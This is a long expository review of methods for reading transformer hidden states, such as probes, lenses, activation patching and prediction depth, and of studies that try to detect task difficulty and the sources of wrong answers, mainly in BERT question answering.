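# Detecting task difficulty and sources of error from a transformer's intermediate layers

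## Hidden states and the tools for reading them

A transformer is a neural network that turns an input text into an output through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers it receives from the layer below. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Anyone with a model's weights can record the numbers between the layers, called hidden states. Since about 2019, many researchers have tried to establish what these states contain. One question is whether, when a model answers wrongly, its hidden states can show that the task was hard for it or which step on the way to the answer failed.

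A model's answer often doesn't show where an error came from. If a model names the wrong capital for the country where a footballer was born, it may have identified the wrong country, or identified the right country and recalled the wrong city. The output can look the same in both cases. Sometimes the right information is present inside the model but doesn't reach the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode the direction of a causal relation while their yes/no answers fail to express it.

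A warning that a task is difficult is most useful before the model answers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) examines whether a hidden state from before the first output token predicts if the model's code will be correct. The paper also shows that prompt length alone predicts first-attempt success better than chance. A classifier that uses hidden states may therefore be picking up length or another shallow feature, in which case its accuracy would tell us little about how the model handles the task.

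### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table of embeddings. Every layer then updates the vector at every position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, break this update into two steps. Write h(l, i) for the hidden state at layer l and position i, and leave aside a rescaling operation (layer normalisation). Then:

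m(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + Attention(l, i)

h(l, i) = m(l, i) + FeedForward(m(l, i))

The attention block carries information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the vector at position i with the vectors at the positions available to it, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of linearly transformed vectors from those positions to the vector at position i. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. In one common interpretation, this block is a kind of memory in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the content for each pattern.

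Both blocks add to the vector rather than overwrite it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the vector at each position as a residual stream, which at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so a state from the middle of the network may still carry what the model computed much earlier. But the individual coordinates need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead of single coordinates. The space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

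After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The sequence of hidden states at one position, from the first layer to the last, is that position's trajectory.

BERT, an encoder model from 2019, is trained to fill in missing tokens from the words on both sides, so each of its hidden states can draw on the whole text. The decoder models behind present-day chatbots predict each token from the ones before it, and their attention at position i reaches only as far as i. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls models of BERT's type masked and decoders autoregressive. Hidden states vary with context, whereas older word vectors are fixed for each word. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates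 this advance with the reply "Not too bad actually", where a fixed vector for "bad" misleads but a context-dependent one need not.

For a decoder, the last token of the prompt is the natural one to examine. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* explains, its hidden state has had access to every earlier token, and the model produces the next token from it. No position in BERT has quite that role, so an experimenter has to decide whether to examine the words of the question, the passage or the answer.

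### Reading a hidden state

The simplest tool is a plot made with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a collection of hidden states varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and plots each state by its position along the two. If the answer tokens move away from the rest of the text over successive layers, a series of these plots can show it without labels. But the directions of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the task. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the open model Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions emerge at layer 4 and dominate the covariance of the hidden states. A PCA plot of those states would presumably show little besides the outliers. Conversely, two groups of points that overlap in the plot may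 be easy to separate in the full space.

A probe looks for one property that the experimenter has chosen in advance. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a classifier that maps the internal representations of an already trained model to some property of interest; the model itself stays frozen. For a yes/no property, such as whether the answer will be correct, a linear probe computes

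score = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability p. To fit the probe, the experimenter collects hidden states with known labels y (1 or 0) and searches for the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], plus a penalty on the size of w. The penalty is there because a hidden state may have thousands of dimensions while the training set has a few hundred examples, and under those conditions some w will separate the training data by accident.

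We can tell whether the probe has found anything only by testing it on examples outside its training set. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a probe of this type at every layer on 80% of the states and tests it on the remaining 20%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits the data more carefully. States from one chain of written reasoning resemble each other closely, so the paper divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on none of that group's states. Choosing the layer requires similar care. A model with forty layers yields forty probes, and the best of their test scores will look respectable even if all forty probes are worthless. The remedy is to fit the probes on one set of examples, pick the layer on a second, and report the chosen probe's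 score on a third.

A small neural network can replace the linear formula and detect properties that no single direction captures. Researchers disagree about whether this is an advantage. Belinkov cites an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state holds. But Hewitt and Liang found that non-linear probes also tend to do well on control tasks, where the labels are random and a probe can succeed only by memorising them. The linear probe seems the better default for studying errors, because its success shows that the information is easily accessible. If it fails, the property may be missing from the state or present in a form that no linear formula can pick out.

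Most papers that probe for correctness report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. If a probe assigns 0.9 and 0.4 to two correct answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two wrong ones, three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order (0.9 over 0.6, 0.9 over 0.2, 0.4 over 0.2) and one is not (0.4 under 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is more informative than accuracy when one outcome is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, only 17% of the states from LLaMA 3.1 8B count as positive on average. A probe that gave every state the same low score would be right 83% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

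For graded labels, such as the share of people who solve a problem, many papers use the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks of the predictions and the ranks of the true values. It is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they have no consistent relation.

Probes need labels, and the logit lens does not. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's own output map to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

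LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

where W is the unembedding matrix. The result is a list of the tokens that the state favours. The procedure makes some sense because later layers only add to the residual stream, and on GPT-2 the decoded distributions do move fairly steadily towards the final answer. They also yield a prediction depth, the earliest layer from which the decoded prediction no longer changes. On other models the method works badly. Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable out of GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21, and for BLOOM and OPT 125M the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token again. They also found a systematic preference for certain words. At most layers of GPT-Neo this bias came to 4 or 5 bits, whereas the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and its 12-billion-parameter relative differ by 0.0068 bits on the same kind of measure.

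Their tuned lens applies a correction for each layer, a matrix A and a vector b, before the output map: TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b). The lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution rather than the true answer, so training does not reward it for learning things the model has not learned. The correction reduced the bias considerably and improved the decoded predictions throughout. A correction fitted at one layer also works at neighbouring layers, with a penalty that grows as the covariances of their hidden states diverge (the Spearman correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). Both lenses return only single tokens that the hidden state makes likely as output. If a middle layer represents the footballer's country as a step towards finding the capital, a lens may or may not show it.

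In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) get fuller descriptions of hidden states by having the model write them. They run a source prompt and save one hidden state, sometimes transforming it. They then run a different prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is", replace the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, and let the model continue. They used a prompt that asks for descriptions to read the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at successive early layers of Vicuna 13B. The model described a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, a royal title at layer 4, and Diana herself only at layer 6.

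A Patchscope was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of twelve tasks that involved extracting a fact about an entity. For company CEOs, the Patchscope's accuracy was 47.8% and the probe's was 5.0%. The comparison somewhat favored the Patchscope, however. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted it as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of target layer, while the probe had a single guess, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe. They also concede that the layers after the insertion can contribute knowledge of their own, so the output may include information that the hidden state did not contain.

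### Changing a hidden state

Activation patching replaces some of a model's hidden states during a run to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces the state at a chosen layer and position with the saved one, and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the substitution has an effect. The method only detects what differs between the prompts, so it misses mechanisms that work the same way for both landmarks, such as whatever makes the model answer with a city.

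The direction of the substitution also affects the conclusion. Placing a state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer, while the reverse substitution tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not equivalent. If the answer depends on two components together, restoring only one does not fix it, but damaging either one breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, as with the backup components found in real models, damaging one leaves the answer unchanged.

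If patching one attention head moves a logit difference by 0.5, the head may contribute a different amount once an earlier head has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time cannot in general detect such a difference. For idealised linear connections and a class of cubic hypotheses about how the sites interact, the method cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the class with two sites and 71.4% with five. The problem may be smaller in practice. When Kadu et al. changed both an earlier and a later head in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, the later head's effect moved by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, though they treat this result as exploratory.

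Steering adds a direction to a hidden state instead of replacing it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes the direction as the difference between hidden states on a pair of contrasting prompts, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses a dataset of contrasting pairs instead of one. In a typical example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) subtracts the mean state of ordinary items from the mean state of items where the response derails, scales the difference to a unit vector v, and adds αv to the hidden state h at layer 40 for every token. The number α sets the strength and sign of the change, and a run with α = 0 serves as the control.

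Braun notes that even where steering works on average, it does nothing on some inputs or moves the output the wrong way, and that strong pushes can degrade the text. Bhattarai and Alhanai's *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works best where the two groups of examples are far apart relative to their spread (a correlation of 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets). A failed attempt at steering may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the direction, so it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

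### Decodable, used and causal

Experiments with these tools can support three different claims: that information about difficulty or error is decodable from a hidden state, that the model uses this information, and that the state caused a particular error. A probe's high score on new questions establishes only the first claim, and the prompt-length example shows that this may mean little.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether models use the information that probes can decode, on a task where the right computation is known. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the hidden states (on the harder variants the correlation with true depth was 0.67), but removing the directions that encode depth did not lower accuracy on those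 variants. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to the opening bracket it must match, lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicate that the depth directions do help compute where attention goes. The models have only two layers with one head each, so the result may not carry over to large ones. Earlier results on language data are also mixed. Belinkov describes one study in which adjusting hidden states with a probe's help improved a model's grammatical agreement, and another in which removing an easily decoded property did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

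Showing that a hidden state caused an error requires a failed run and a replacement state that corrects it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses this approach, inserting hidden states from runs in which the model writes out its reasoning into runs in which it answers directly. On average, 17% of the inserted states recovered the answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B.

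Even when a patch restores the correct answer, it does not show where the failure began. A state from layer 30 of a successful run reflects the correct computation in the layers below, so inserting it may restore the answer even if the fault arose at layer 10. A sharp change in recovery between neighbouring points in the network is better evidence of location. In the bracket models, a patch just before the second layer's attention block recovered essentially no answers, while a patch just after it recovered all of them, so the decisive step occurs inside that block.

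## BERT answering questions from a passage

In an early attempt to trace wrong answers back through a transformer's layers, Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, recorded BERT's hidden states after every layer while it looked for answers in short passages. They concluded that the states go through four phases, and that errors, sometimes along with their causes, are recognisable even in early layers. Plots and probes support the phases, but the evidence about errors comes almost entirely from plots of single examples. Later researchers have had mixed success in quantifying that evidence.

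### The questions

BERT isn't originally trained to answer questions, so Van Aken and colleagues added a small output layer and trained the whole network further on questions with known answers, a step called fine-tuning. Most of the answers are stretches of the passage, so the output layer scores each token as a possible start and a possible end of the answer.

The experiments used three datasets. SQuAD contains 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, most of which only require matching the question to a sentence with slightly different wording. HotpotQA contains 112,000 questions that require facts from several parts of a text. bAbI consists of 20 sets of artificial puzzles, some of which require a step of deduction, and has a vocabulary of 230 words. HotpotQA and bAbI label the supporting facts, which are the sentences a reader needs to answer the question. For SQuAD, the supporting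 fact is the sentence that contains the answer.

BERT scored 87.9 out of 100 on SQuAD and 93.4 on bAbI. On HotpotQA, it scored 56.8 when the passage included irrelevant sentences and 80.4 when it received only the supporting facts. Much of BERT's difficulty with HotpotQA therefore seems to have come from finding the right sentences in a long text.

The paper uses two questions as examples throughout. The first, from SQuAD, is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" According to its passage, detention is among the most common punishments in schools in several countries, including these two. The second, from bAbI, is "What is Emily afraid of?", and its passage consists of eight short sentences such as "Sheep are afraid of wolves." The answer is cats, because Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of cats. No sentence mentions both Emily and cats, so matching words is not enough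 to find the answer.

### Plots and probes

For each example, van Aken and colleagues plotted the tokens as points, with one plot per layer. They used PCA to reduce the hidden states to two dimensions and took the distance between two points as a sign of how closely the model relates the tokens. They chose PCA over two other methods they tried because it produced the most distinct clusters.

A flat plot can show clusters that don't exist in the full space, so the researchers also ran k-means on the original vectors. This algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The clusters agreed with the plots, according to the paper, but this was a weak check because the researchers set k to the number of clusters they had already seen in the plot and reported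 no measure of the agreement.

The probes follow a design called edge probing, which Ian Tenney and others had introduced shortly before. An edge probe receives the hidden states of only the tokens it has to classify. To decide whether "he" and "Leo Strauss" refer to the same person, for instance, it gets only the states of those words. If it succeeds, the model must already have moved the relevant context into those states. Van Aken and colleagues combined the states into a single vector and passed it to a small two-layer neural network. Because their probes are not linear, a high score doesn't show that the information is easily accessible.

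They fitted a probe at every layer for each of five tasks:

- naming the category of an entity, such as person or place
- deciding whether two expressions refer to the same entity (coreference)
- naming the relation between two entities
- naming the type of a question
- deciding whether a sentence is a supporting fact for a given question

The score is the macro-averaged F1. F1 combines the share of true cases that the probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Macro-averaging gives every class equal weight, however rare.

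### Four phases

In the first layers, tokens cluster by topic. In the plot of the detention passage at layer 2, words about schools form one group and country names form another, much as they would in a plot of older, fixed word vectors. The probes for entities, coreference and relations score low in these layers.

In the middle layers, the clusters reflect the content of the specific passage. "Detention", "schools" and the countries that use detention cluster together. In the other example, "Emily" is close to "wolf" and "Wolves", which looks like the first half of the deduction. The probes improve over the same layers, first for entities and later for coreference and relations. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found a similar order in BERT: parts of speech, then sentence structure, entities, the roles of participants in an event, and coreference.

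The question's tokens then move close to supporting evidence in the passage. In the punishment example, they move into the same region as the sentence about detention. In the Emily example, they move close to "Wolves are afraid of cats", which contains the answer, but not to "Emily is a wolf", which is also needed. On SQuAD and bAbI, the supporting-fact probe improves from layer to layer and does best in the higher layers, although in some examples the question and its evidence are already close in earlier layers.

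In the last layers, most clusters break up and the answer ("detention" or "cats") is separated from the other tokens, sometimes with other candidate answers nearby. Scores on the general language tasks fall again here, most clearly in the HotpotQA model, presumably because fine-tuning has adapted these layers to picking out an answer.

The boundaries between the phases are less sharp than this account may suggest. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but with information more spread out across layers than the peaks in probe scores suggest. Tenney and colleagues observed that BERT often revises a lower-level decision once higher-level information is available. An error may therefore appear in one layer and disappear in a later one.

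Studies also differ on which layers connect the question to the passage. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) used the gradients of the output to estimate which passage words matter most for the answer at each layer. On SQuAD, words that also occur in the question made up 23% of the five most important words in the first layer and 12% in the last. They concluded that the initial layers connect question and passage, whereas van Aken and colleagues place this step in the upper half of the network. The two methods measure different things, so both results may be right, but it would be risky to use either one to attribute a failed match between question and passage to a particular layer.

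### HotpotQA and GPT-2

The supporting-fact probe did poorly on HotpotQA in every layer, and its scores for the fine-tuned model stayed close to those for BERT without fine-tuning. Even the modest scores in the first five layers are misleading, because the probe put every sentence in the more common class, which yields decent accuracy without solving the task. Van Aken and colleagues conclude from this that BERT answers poorly on this dataset because it cannot identify the right facts.

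This explanation fits the jump from 56.8 to 80.4 when BERT received only the supporting facts. But the probe may also score poorly because it has to judge a whole sentence from one combined vector. A more direct test would check whether BERT fails mainly on the questions where the probe picks the wrong sentences, but the paper reports only averages. Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the sentence it has marked as relevant, which later experiments on decoder models examine.

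The paper also includes a preliminary comparison with the small version of GPT-2, a decoder, using plots but no probes. In nearly every layer of GPT-2, the first token lay so far from the others that the researchers had to remove it to see any structure in the rest. In the last layer, the Emily question and its supporting fact stood apart from the other sentences, as in BERT. However, the irrelevant sentence "Sheep are afraid of wolves" also stood apart, and the answer, "cats", stayed with the rest of its sentence. Van Aken and colleagues regard the comparison as a sign that their findings extend beyond BERT. But GPT-2 scored 99.9 on bAbI, so a model can apparently answer such questions very well without clearly separating the answer from the other tokens, as BERT does in its fourth phase.

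### Two patterns of failure

Van Aken and colleagues report that when BERT gives a wrong answer with reasonable confidence, the plots look much like those of a correct answer, except that the phases centre on the wrong candidate. The earlier layers may show why. In their example from SQuAD, BERT wrongly answers "lectures". The question's tokens lie close to a sentence that contains this word but is not the supporting fact, while the real supporting fact doesn't stand out from the rest of the passage. This suggests that BERT extracted an answer competently, but from the wrong sentence.

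They also name misresolved coreference as a possible cause. If a passage mentions two people and the model links "he" to the wrong one, the middle layers should show the pronoun close to the wrong name. The main text gives no example, so this remained a suggestion. Later work on binding has studied mix-ups between entities directly.

When confidence is low, the phases don't develop. The vectors still change at every layer, but either most tokens stay in one homogeneous cluster or the topical clusters from the first phase persist into late layers. The answer is often far from the correct one, and the plots don't show any particular fact or referent to be the cause.

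*VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020) turned the method into a web tool that lets users move through the layers of a fine-tuned BERT and enter their own passages and questions. The paper also offers a rule of thumb for interpreting wrong answers. If the wrong answer is of the same type as the right one, the model has usually matched the question to the wrong fact, which is visible in the third phase. If the type is also wrong, the phases have often broken down altogether.

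The 2019 paper's claim that the "rough difficulty" of a task is visible at a glance rests on this contrast. Distinct clusters, with the answer separated from the passage, indicate that the model has found a likely answer, while a single cloud indicates that it has not. VisBERT likewise reports that the clusters become blurrier as the model's confidence falls. But confidence is not the same as difficulty. The "lectures" question was too hard for BERT, yet its plots, as described, would resemble those of a question that BERT answers correctly. The plots could at most identify the questions on which the model fails to settle on an answer. Neither paper measures how blurred the clusters are or compares the blur with human difficulty or the model's success rate, and VisBERT leaves predicting a model's certainty from early layers to future work.

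### Problems with the evidence

The main weakness is that we don't know how often the diagnosis is right. Van Aken and colleagues drew their examples at random from the test sets, but they show only a few and don't count how many wrong answers follow either pattern. They also don't say how often a question matches the wrong fact when the answer is correct. Without both figures, we can't tell whether a mismatch in the plot is a reliable sign of error.

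The person looking at the plot also has information that would be missing in practice. The plot shows the supporting fact in its own color, and for a new passage VisBERT finds that fact by looking for the sentence that contains the correct answer, which the user has to supply. Someone who doesn't know the answer can see which sentence the question is grouped with, but can't tell whether it is the right one.

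Tokens may also lie close together in the plots for other reasons. At layer 7 of the SQuAD model, tokens cluster by sentence, which the paper attributes to the word-order information in BERT's input. The tokens of a supporting fact would then lie together whether or not the model represents them as relevant. Shared vocabulary could also bring the question close to its evidence. For example, the punishment question and the sentence about detention both contain "common", "UK" and "Ireland".

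An example from Ramnath and colleagues shows that closeness in a plot can be misleading. BERT was asked how many appearances the Broncos had made in the Super Bowl, and the correct answer was eight. The passage also contained the number four, and the points for "four" and "eight" stayed very close together at all 12 layers. A reader of the plots would have expected BERT to confuse the two numbers, but it answered correctly, and the researchers could not find the layer at which it distinguished them. Although they used a different reduction method, t-SNE, the warning applies to any plot that discards most of the dimensions. On SQuAD questions that ask for a quantity, other numbers in the passage gained importance in the later layers, and BERT still gave the exact answer 87% of the time.

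The coreference probe also has problems. Its scores hardly changed with fine-tuning, and van Aken and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning has little effect on such abilities. *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein, 2021) tested this conclusion on Quoref, a dataset whose questions generally require working out who a pronoun refers to. A fully fine-tuned BERT reached an F1 of 69.5, while a version with only its output layer fine-tuned reached 10.2. Yet the coreference probe scored 83.1 on the first and 81.7 on the second.

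The reason seems to be the probe's test data. Most pairs of expressions in it don't refer to the same entity, and many pairs also occur in the training data. Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote a program that repeats the label of any pair it has seen before and otherwise guesses according to how common each label is. Without using any hidden states, it scored 78.1, compared with 81.2 for the original BERT. On only the pairs that do corefer, their best fine-tuned model improved on the original by 13.3 percentage points. They argue that the same flaw affects the 2019 study, which used the same data, though its macro-averaged scores should be less sensitive to the imbalance. A high average on this probe is weak evidence that BERT understood a particular pronoun in a particular passage.

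Van Aken and colleagues didn't intervene in the model, so they can't show that the wrong match caused the answer "lectures". De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) intervened, but with a different aim, in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* They trained small classifiers to predict, from the hidden states up to a given layer, which input tokens the model doesn't need. They then replaced those tokens with an uninformative vector and ran the model again. Training rewarded the classifiers for removing as many tokens as possible while keeping the output nearly the same.

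In one example from De Cao and colleagues, the question is where the Broncos practised, and the passage mentions both Stanford University, where they practised, and the Santa Clara Marriott, where they stayed. The classifiers could discard the hotel only from about layers 13 to 16 of a 24-layer BERT, so the earlier hidden states apparently hadn't ruled it out. When BERT answered a question wrongly, the classifiers still kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that the correct answer was still a candidate. If so, an error that looks like steady progress towards the wrong answer may be closer to a narrow choice between two candidates. But their method finds the tokens that preserve the model's answer, right or wrong, and doesn't test what would have corrected a wrong one.

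### Measuring the clusters

Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues had noticed that the answer's tokens lie close together in the upper layers when the model answers correctly, and are mixed in with the rest of the passage when it doesn't. In 2020, they tried to measure this pattern instead of judging it by eye. Muttenthaler's master's thesis, *Subjective Question Answering* (2020), illustrates the pattern with one randomly chosen question for each outcome. The question the model got wrong was "what is the quality of the chicken?", and the answer was "The chicken was perfectly cooked and pretty tasty". The answer's tokens neither formed a cluster nor separated from the passage.

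The measure is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of the answer tokens. For n tokens with states a₁ to aₙ at a given layer, it is

s = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(aⱼ, aₖ), summed over all pairs j < k

where cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Before the calculation, Muttenthaler removed minor variation with PCA, keeping 95% of the variance. The model was DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with six layers, and the questions came from SQuAD and from SubjQA, a dataset about opinions in reviews of products, hotels and other things.

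On SubjQA, the similarity at layer 5 was above 0.5 for about 64% of the correct answers and 29% of the wrong ones. A detector that flagged every answer at 0.5 or below would therefore catch about 71% of the errors, but also flag about 36% of the correct answers. Muttenthaler does not explain why some wrong answers have a high similarity, and notes that the results show only a correlation. These wrong answers may be the confident errors described in the 2019 study, but nobody seems to have checked.

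Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, then trained a small neural network on the mean and spread of the similarities at each of the six layers to predict whether an answer was correct. They compared the network with heuristics such as the predicted answer's length and its word overlap with the question. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 on test questions.

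| Information used | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the more common outcome) | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Heuristics | 87.2 | 61.9 |
| Answer-token similarities | 49.2 | 69.4 |
| Best combination | 88.4 | 76.4 |

On SQuAD, the similarities alone were barely better than no information, and they added about one point to the heuristics. On SubjQA they beat the heuristics and added 14.5 points. The value of the hidden states thus depended heavily on how far one could get without them. (The heuristics were not entirely free of hidden states, since one of them compared the question and the answer at the last layer.)

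In two cases, including the similarities corrected a misclassification by the heuristics. One SQuAD question asks what term Eisenhower used to describe the character of communism, and the correct answer is "atheistic". The model answered wrongly, but the heuristics classified its answer as correct. The similarity never rose above 0.31, and including it changed the classification to incorrect. The other question was about baths at a hotel. The model correctly answered "great bathroom", but the heuristics classified this as incorrect. The similarity jumped from 0.29 at layer 3 to 0.62 at layer 4, and including it changed the classification to correct.

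There are several reasons not to treat this as a working error detector. Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the similarity using the tokens of the true answer, which a user wouldn't have, and only for answers of more than one token. The small network learned from several hundred questions with known outcomes, even though the paper's title includes the word "unsupervised". A variant that reached 90.5 on SubjQA received information derived from whether the answer was correct, so its score is an upper limit rather than an achievable result.

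Average similarity differs clearly between correct and wrong answers from layer 4 upwards on SubjQA, and only from layer 5 upwards on the SQuAD test set. The paper also infers that a wrong prediction begins to go wrong at layer 4, but the difference only shows where the two groups become distinguishable by this measure. The fault in a given answer may have arisen earlier, and a low similarity doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong sentence or misread a pronoun.

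### An error with a known cause

Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny (2021), in *What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?*, came closer to a test because they caused the errors themselves. They added a distractor to each passage given to AraBERT, a 12-layer BERT for Arabic. The most effective distractor was an unreadable mix of shuffled words from the question and a random sentence of the passage. People could still find the answer easily, but AraBERT's share of exactly correct answers on the Arabic part of the TyDi QA dataset fell from 68.9% to 48.5%.

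The plots showed the same four phases as in English, and Albilali and colleagues illustrate them with layers 2, 5, 7 and 11. They then examined a question about when the footballer Kevin De Bruyne joined Manchester City. With the original passage, AraBERT correctly answered 2015. With the distractor added, it answered 2012, a year mentioned in the distractor. At layer 7, the question's tokens lay among the distractor's tokens and far from those of the supporting fact.

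The distractor was the only difference between the two inputs, so it must have caused the change. This makes it a better-supported case of a question matching the wrong evidence than the "lectures" example. Albilali and colleagues conclude that locating the supporting fact in the middle layers contributes to correct answers. But their layer 7 plot for the original passage also shows the question far from the supporting fact. At layer 11 in the same run, the years 2010, 2012 and 2014 were close to 2015, and the remaining tokens were scattered instead of forming a separate group. By the standards of the earlier studies, both plots suggest a wrong answer, but AraBERT answered correctly in this run.

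## How deep in the network a prediction settles

Van Aken and colleagues judged by eye whether BERT had settled on an answer. It is more precise to find the layer at which a network's prediction stops changing. If hard inputs take more layers than easy ones, this layer would show how hard an input is for the network, without requiring the correct answer. This idea holds up fairly well for image classifiers. But in language models that write out long chains of reasoning, recent studies have found that late settling tends to accompany correct answers.

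### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced the measure and named it prediction depth. After every layer of a trained network, they placed a nearest-neighbour classifier. It takes an input's hidden state, finds the 30 training examples whose states at that layer are closest, and returns the most common class among them. The prediction depth of an input x is the earliest layer from which this classifier always agrees with the network's final prediction:

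depth(x) = min { l : c(m, x) = ŷ(x) for all m ≥ l }

where c(m, x) is the class that the neighbours give after layer m, and ŷ(x) is the network's final prediction. The definition doesn't mention the true class of x, so wrong predictions have a depth too.

Suppose a 12-layer network classifies two photographs, A and B, as cats. The table gives the neighbours' verdict after each layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
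|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| B | frog | frog | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat |

Photograph A has a depth of 4 because the match at layer 2 doesn't last. Photograph B has a depth of 10, but only because of layer 9. If 14 of the 30 neighbours at that layer are dogs, 13 are cats and 3 are frogs, replacing one dog with a cat would change the depth from 10 to 7. The depth of one input in one network can therefore be rather arbitrary, and Baldock and colleagues averaged many of their results over up to 250 trained networks.

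The experiments covered three types of network and four image datasets. Predictions that settled in early layers were more likely to be correct on images outside the training set. Networks retrained on different random subsets of the data mostly agreed about images whose predictions settled in early layers, and often disagreed about those whose predictions settled in late layers. Predictions that settled in early layers also tended to stop changing early in training.

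Depth was also related to two kinds of margin. The output margin is the gap between the two largest logits, and the input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that would alter the prediction. Across test images in the CIFAR10 dataset, average depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the output margin and −0.69 with the input margin, so predictions that settled later tended to have smaller margins. Baldock and colleagues then trained a network with a loss that doesn't reward large margins. The average output margin fell from about 16 to 0.0002, and images of the same class clustered together only in the last layers. They acknowledge that other effects of the unusual training may have contributed.

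An early prediction can still be wrong. The networks early and consistently classified some birds in flight against a blue sky as aeroplanes. These errors resemble BERT's confident answer "lectures", where the model also appeared to have settled on the wrong candidate. A detector that flagged only late predictions would miss these errors.

For other images, the early layers gave the right prediction and later layers changed it to a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 images that settled late when the network hadn't trained on them, but early when it had. The full network classified 25% of them correctly, while the nearest-neighbour classifier at layer 4 classified 98% correctly. This shows that a late change of prediction can make it worse, though selecting the images required training on their true labels, which limits how useful this is.

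### From images to language models

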